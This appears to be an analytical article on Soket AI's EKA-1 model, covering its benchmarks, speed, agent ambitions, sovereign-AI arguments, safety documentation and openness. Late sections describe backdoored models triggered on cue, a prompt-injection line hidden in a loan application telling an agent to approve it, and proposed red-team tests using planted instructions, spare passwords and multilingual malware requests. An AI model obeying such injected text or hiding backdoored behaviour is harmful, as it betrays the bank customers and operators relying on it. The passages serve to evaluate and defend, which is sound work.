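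Soket attributes EKA-1's weak scores on mathematics and IFEval to the lack of reinforcement learning. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, which makes them well suited to that kind of training. Gnani.ai's experience supports this explanation, since reinforcement learning improved its model's mathematics and instruction following. But it also made the model worse at finding answers in Indian-language passages, because the rewards didn't require it to answer in the language requested, and Gnani.ai had to add a separate reward to fix this. Reinforcement learning could similarly lower EKA-1's score on XQuAD-IN, which tests the same skill and is one of its better results.

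### Can the HumanEval lead be trusted?

The HumanEval scores probably can't be used to rank the models. HumanEval has 164 problems, each of which gives the start of a Python function and asks the model to complete it. EKA-1's score corresponds to 156 solved problems, GPT-OSS-20B's to 149, and Gemma 4's to only 57.

Yet Gemma 4 has the best score of all eight models, 95.5%, on MBPP, which also asks for short Python functions. A model that scores that high should not fail two-thirds of HumanEval. GLM-4.7-Flash shows nearly the same gap, with 41.5 on HumanEval and 88.9 on MBPP, and Muse-Glimmer shows a smaller one. Gemma-4-31B, a somewhat larger model from the same family as Gemma 4, scores 100% on SvelteBench, a separate coding test.

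The most likely cause is the format. MBPP describes the function in a sentence, while HumanEval supplies unfinished code. A chat model may respond to unfinished code by rewriting the whole function and adding an explanation, and a test program that expects only the missing lines would mark a correct solution as wrong. Alternatively, the models may have reasoned for so long that they hit a limit before answering, although this should have lowered their MBPP scores too. Gemma 4 sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, but BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026) found this in only 3.6% of its responses, a rate that would affect about six HumanEval problems.

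EKA-1's own HumanEval score of 95.1 may still be correct. But HumanEval dates from 2021, and its problems and close copies of them have spread widely online, so a high score can partly reflect memorization. EKA-1 also came last of the eight models on MBPP+, which would be odd if it were the best at programming. The MBPP scores are the better guide, and they put EKA-1 slightly behind its competitors. Anyone with the hardware can download all eight models and rerun HumanEval with each model's recommended settings.

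### Speed

EKA-1's speed is more impressive than its scores. Soket measured it with 100 simultaneous requests on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. When answers grew from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, the average time per token rose by only 23%. For the longest answers, EKA-1 produced more tokens per second than any other model in the test.

EKA-1 was 3.2 times as fast as Sarvam-30B on vLLM and 3.0 times as fast on SGLang. Sarvam-30B is a natural comparison because it is a mixture-of-experts model that, as Lokmat Times' *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models* (2026) reported, Sarvam also trained from scratch. Against Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same hybrid design, EKA-1 was 2.3 times as fast on SGLang but only 1.2 times as fast on vLLM. Much of the advantage over Sarvam-30B therefore probably comes from the hybrid design, with a smaller and less certain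 gain from Soket's own changes.

Soket ran these tests on an intermediate version of EKA-1, but that shouldn't matter much, because speed depends mainly on the size and arrangement of the layers, which training doesn't change. A bigger limitation is that the largest gains come with very long outputs. Someone who wants a two-paragraph answer in Hindi will benefit more from the tokenizer.

### LOOP and the case for agents

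Shortly before releasing the weights, Soket launched Soket Console, a platform for developers, and LOOP, an open-source agent harness. A harness is the software that turns a model's text into actions. It passes the model a task and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, adds the result to the context, and repeats until the task is finished. Evertiq describes LOOP as "trained for long-running agentic tasks", which is odd because developers normally train the model rather than the harness.

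Business Standard called EKA-1 "the first model of its kind" that can complete tasks rather than just answer questions, but that isn't true in any ordinary sense. GPT-OSS-20B could already call tools and run code in August 2025, and Gnani.ai's model also uses tools. Soket hasn't published agent results to support the claim. The eleven benchmarks above consist of short, separate questions, so a model can do well on them and still go wrong forty steps into a task.

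No independent test of EKA-1 seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026, four days after the weights were released. The most useful test would run EKA-1 and its competitors in the same harness on the same real software repairs, then compare how many each completes and at what cost. EKA-1's speed would help it in such a test, but its weakness at following exact instructions would probably hurt it.

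## What does Upperwal mean by ethical and sovereign AI, and what has Soket done about safety?

Upperwal's public statements about AI are short, and most of them concern who should build it. In his 2024 interview with Analytics India Magazine, he called Soket "a research-first company" that makes products for businesses, but said its "primary thesis" was converging towards AGI, which he thought might be born in India. He also said India needs its own foundation models. The country is known for providing services, he argued, but AI is about building sovereign technology. He said he knew "how necessary it is" because he had worked with the government, but didn't explain what he had seen there.

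By December 2026 he was arguing, in a statement that Business Standard carried, that a nation's autonomy will depend on "its ability to build and control its own ...". He seems to use "control" to mean that a country owns and runs its AI, but AI safety researchers use the word to mean stopping a very capable system from doing things its operators don't want. A model that India fully owned could still delete files it had been told to leave alone.

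Upperwal doesn't discuss that problem in the interview, his conference biography or the funding announcement, and no other public remarks by him on AI risk, alignment or regulation have turned up. He may well have views on them. Analytics India Magazine described him as a big fan of Ilya Sutskever, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling AI smarter than people, and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote a book about containing the technology. But both men are also famous for building AI, so this is weak evidence of an interest in safety.

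The silence mattered little in 2024, when Soket's best model couldn't do school arithmetic. The company now plans to build trillion-parameter models that act as agents, so the silence matters more.

### What "ethical" covers

The magazine called Soket the first Indian startup working towards "ethical AGI" in the headline of the 2024 interview, but neither it nor Upperwal defined the phrase. IIT Gandhinagar and Soket AI later gave a better idea on the AIKosh page for their training corpus, where they promise open research, energy-efficient training, "bias-aware" datasets that represent India's languages and cultures, and "responsible, ethical, and safe AI deployment". Upperwal's biography from Analytics India Magazine also emphasises "ethical, open-source, and energy-efficient development".

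Most of this is about fairness and access. Only safe deployment might include keeping a capable system under human control, and the AIKosh page doesn't explain the term. The page also describes Soket as helping people build "human-aligned intelligence". In AI safety, an aligned system pursues the goals its developers intended, even when they can't check its work. Soket probably means something closer to cultural fit, because the next sentence describes AI that reflects India's "diversity, languages, and values". That doesn't settle how a model should answer questions about caste or religious conversion, since Indians disagree strongly about both.

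Other Indian groups have made "bias-aware" more concrete. According to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), researchers at AI4Bharat built a benchmark called Indic-Bias, which tests whether a model answers questions relevant to different communities and religions equally well. One of them, Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, also studies whether people with less education, who phrase questions differently, get equally good answers. The data company Karya held workshops to learn what bias meant to the communities it worked with. Participants completed sentences such as "Sometimes I feel because I'm a woman, I cannot do ___".

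None of the eleven benchmarks Soket highlighted measures bias, but the company could run Indic-Bias on EKA-1 now. Upperwal seems to understand that good data needs people and money as well as chips. In 2025 he told Inc42 that Soket had asked the government for 14.5 crore (145 million) rupees in cash, largely to curate and clean datasets. He didn't know then whether Soket would get the money.

Energy efficiency is easier to check. EKA-1 should need little electricity to answer questions, since it uses only about a seventh of its parameters for each token. Training was less efficient, taking 794,000 GPU-hours. At the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, that comes to about 560 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment, or roughly what 400 people in India use in a year. Soket could probably have cut that substantially by using the chips more fully.

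### The case for building models in India

Foreign suppliers can cut off Indian customers. In July 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. In *Why India Wants Sovereign AI Assets*, Shaikh (2025) presents the withdrawal as a warning about relying on foreign infrastructure. In 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced AI models, as Shaastra reported.

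Soket depends on foreign suppliers too. It trained EKA-1 on American chips, and the United States has restricted chip exports before. Maya Sherman, a policy researcher interviewed in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), sees sovereign AI as largely a matter of geopolitics. Partial independence is still useful. A chip embargo would delay Soket's next model but leave EKA-1 running, whereas a company that rents a foreign model over the internet can suddenly lose access to it.

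A downloaded foreign model, though, is just as hard to take away. Google can't switch off a copy of Gemma 4 on an Indian bank's own machines, and Gemma 4 beats EKA-1 on eight of Soket's eleven benchmarks. But Sashikumaar Ganesan, the founder of ZenteiQ, told Shaastra that companies share open-weights models because it improves their own ecosystems, and that they may eventually stop. India would then have ageing free models and, without companies like Soket, few people who knew how to train replacements.

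This is probably the best argument for Project EKA. If the project is insurance, EKA-1 doesn't have to beat Gemma 4 today, but Soket's models do have to stay close enough to be a usable substitute.

Soket's own work may not be fully independent of foreign models. In July 2025, Google announced that Soket, Sarvam and Gnani.ai were fine-tuning its Gemma models to build Indian ones. Shaikh considers this pragmatic, given India's limited data and computing power. EKA-1 can't be a fine-tuned Gemma, because 23 of its 52 layers are Mamba-2 layers, which Gemma doesn't have. Soket may have used Gemma for experiments or another product. Foreign models could also have influenced EKA-1 through its training data, which includes text written by AI models.

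#### Banks and defence

Soket's investors and the government put more weight on data control. In Pennant's press release, which Business Standard ran as sponsored content, Pennant's chief executive, Rama Raju, said regulated institutions need locally built models that they can "run on their own infrastructure and govern under their own policies". Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) likewise led with EKA-1's ability to run offline. A bank that runs the model in its own building can keep customer files there instead of trusting a foreign company, and the courts with jurisdiction over it, with the contents.

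But this is mainly an argument for open weights. Soket compared EKA-1 with seven other models that banks can also run on their own machines, and six of those are foreign. A local developer can offer support and adapt the model to Indian rules, which may be worth paying for, though Pennant has an interest in saying so because it has invested in Soket.

The case is stronger for defence. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and a buyer has no reliable way to detect this, so an army has good reason to care who trained its model. Krishnan Narayanan, co-founder of itihaasa Research and Digital, thinks India should build its own models for critical areas such as national security, healthcare and governance, and use global ones for less sensitive work. That sounds sensible, but it would give much of the IT services industry, one of the markets Upperwal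 most wants, no special reason to choose Soket.

#### Languages

The cost argument depends on EKA-1's tokenizer, which uses 69% fewer tokens than Qwen3's for Indian-language text. At the same price per token, a bill of 100 rupees would fall to 31. But the answers also have to be right, and EKA-1 is well behind the best foreign models on exam questions in Indian languages.

Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who founded BharatGen, told Shaastra that a foreign model can't be relied on to answer questions in Marathi about a Maharashtra government resolution on water distribution. The model may not have been trained on the resolution, but a user can paste in the text and ask about it. XQuAD-IN tests roughly this skill of answering questions about a supplied text, and three foreign models scored higher than EKA-1 on it.

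For knowledge that isn't in any document, collecting the data matters more than where the model is trained. Shaastra describes a dish that Bimala Bari, a member of the Ho tribe in Jharkhand, makes from amaltas flowers, which the Ho call "hari ba". When asked for the recipe, an AI model mistook it for a vegetable dish with a similar name. Karya had to record the recipe with Bari's help before any model could learn it. Ho isn't one of India's 22 scheduled languages, so an Indian model could lack the recipe as easily as an American one.

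#### Should India build applications first?

Many investors think so. Inc42 reported in 2025 that venture capitalists had put $1.2 billion into AI applications and only $120 million into foundation models. Like Nilekani, Kunal Shah, founder of the Indian payments company CRED, questioned large Indian models. Aakrit Vaish, a former adviser to the IndiaAI Mission, thought that competing with Llama or ChatGPT would be very expensive and that smaller, specialised models made more sense.

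Supporters of Indian models pointed to DeepSeek's cheap R1, and EKA-1 partly supports their case. Its final training run cost about $1.6 million, so a small company with state-funded chips can afford to train a decent mid-sized model. But Inc42 cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that training one of the most advanced models could cost over $1 billion by 2027, about 37 times Soket's whole seed round. In 2024 Upperwal insisted on small models, which was closer to the sceptics' advice than his current plan is.

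Soket also wants other countries to use its models. AI Spectrum India reported that speakers at the company's February 2026 summit session presented India's AI as relevant to the Global South. By Upperwal's argument, a Kenyan ministry that relied on Soket would give up some of Kenya's autonomy. Open weights reduce that problem, and publishing the full training method would reduce it further.

### Safety testing

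Soket's documentation of risks has been thin from the start. On the Pragna-1B model card, Soket left the "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section as "More Information Needed", the placeholder in Hugging Face's standard template. It could have reported factual errors, such as the one in a Bengali sample on the same card that calls Mahatma Gandhi a leader of the international socialist movement.

This is a common failing. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that projects with documented evaluations were more likely to document risks too. But 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable. Pragna-1B was a small research model, so the omission probably did little harm.

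EKA-1 is a more serious case. Anyone can already download its weights, but Soket has put off publishing safety results until it finishes reinforcement learning. In a press release carried by Webindia123 as *IndiaAI Mission-backed startup Soket AI raises USD 27 million seed round* (2026), Soket says it is developing the model for "critical information infrastructure", including defence, cybersecurity and banking. In Indian law, that term means computer systems whose failure would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The release doesn't mention safety testing, and no published safety results for EKA-1 have turned up elsewhere.

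Testing the model both before and after reinforcement learning would be better than waiting. Waiting has some logic, because reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves and Soket would have to repeat any tests afterwards. But people are using the current version, and Soket can't recall copies they have downloaded.

The release probably adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse, because criminals can already download stronger models. Accidents are probably the bigger risk. EKA-1 broke at least one instruction in 27.4% of IFEval prompts, compared with 5.5% for Gemma 4. An agent in a bank has to follow rules, such as never moving money without approval, over dozens of steps.

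Agents also read text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide a line in a loan application telling the model to approve it, and a model that can call tools might do so. An air gap wouldn't prevent this, because the bank itself brings the document into its system. The developer also can't watch for misuse or fix faults remotely when the model runs offline, so the bank has to do its own monitoring.

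Soket could test for much of this fairly cheaply. It could plant such instructions in documents, and give the agent passwords it doesn't need to see whether it uses them. It could also request malware in Hindi and Tamil as well as English, since a model that refuses in one language may comply in another.

### How open is "open"?

Soket has released EKA-1's tokenizer and its post-trained checkpoint, meaning the model's parameters after fine-tuning. The *EKA-1 Technical Report* doesn't announce the release of the model before fine-tuning, the training code or the 13-trillion-token corpus. Upperwal told Financial Express in March 2026 that Soket was open-sourcing "parts of its datasets", which is a fair description. Outsiders can therefore test how EKA-1 behaves, but they can't check how balanced its training data are or whether they include the HumanEval problems.

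Even the public corpus has an unclear licence. IIT Gandhinagar and Soket AI describe it on AIKosh as "Open Source", but the licence field on the same page lists CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids the commercial use that open-source licences by definition allow. The corpus also contains text from news media, whose publishers may have rights of their own. Until the partners correct the page, a startup that wants to train a commercial model would be wise to assume it needs permission.
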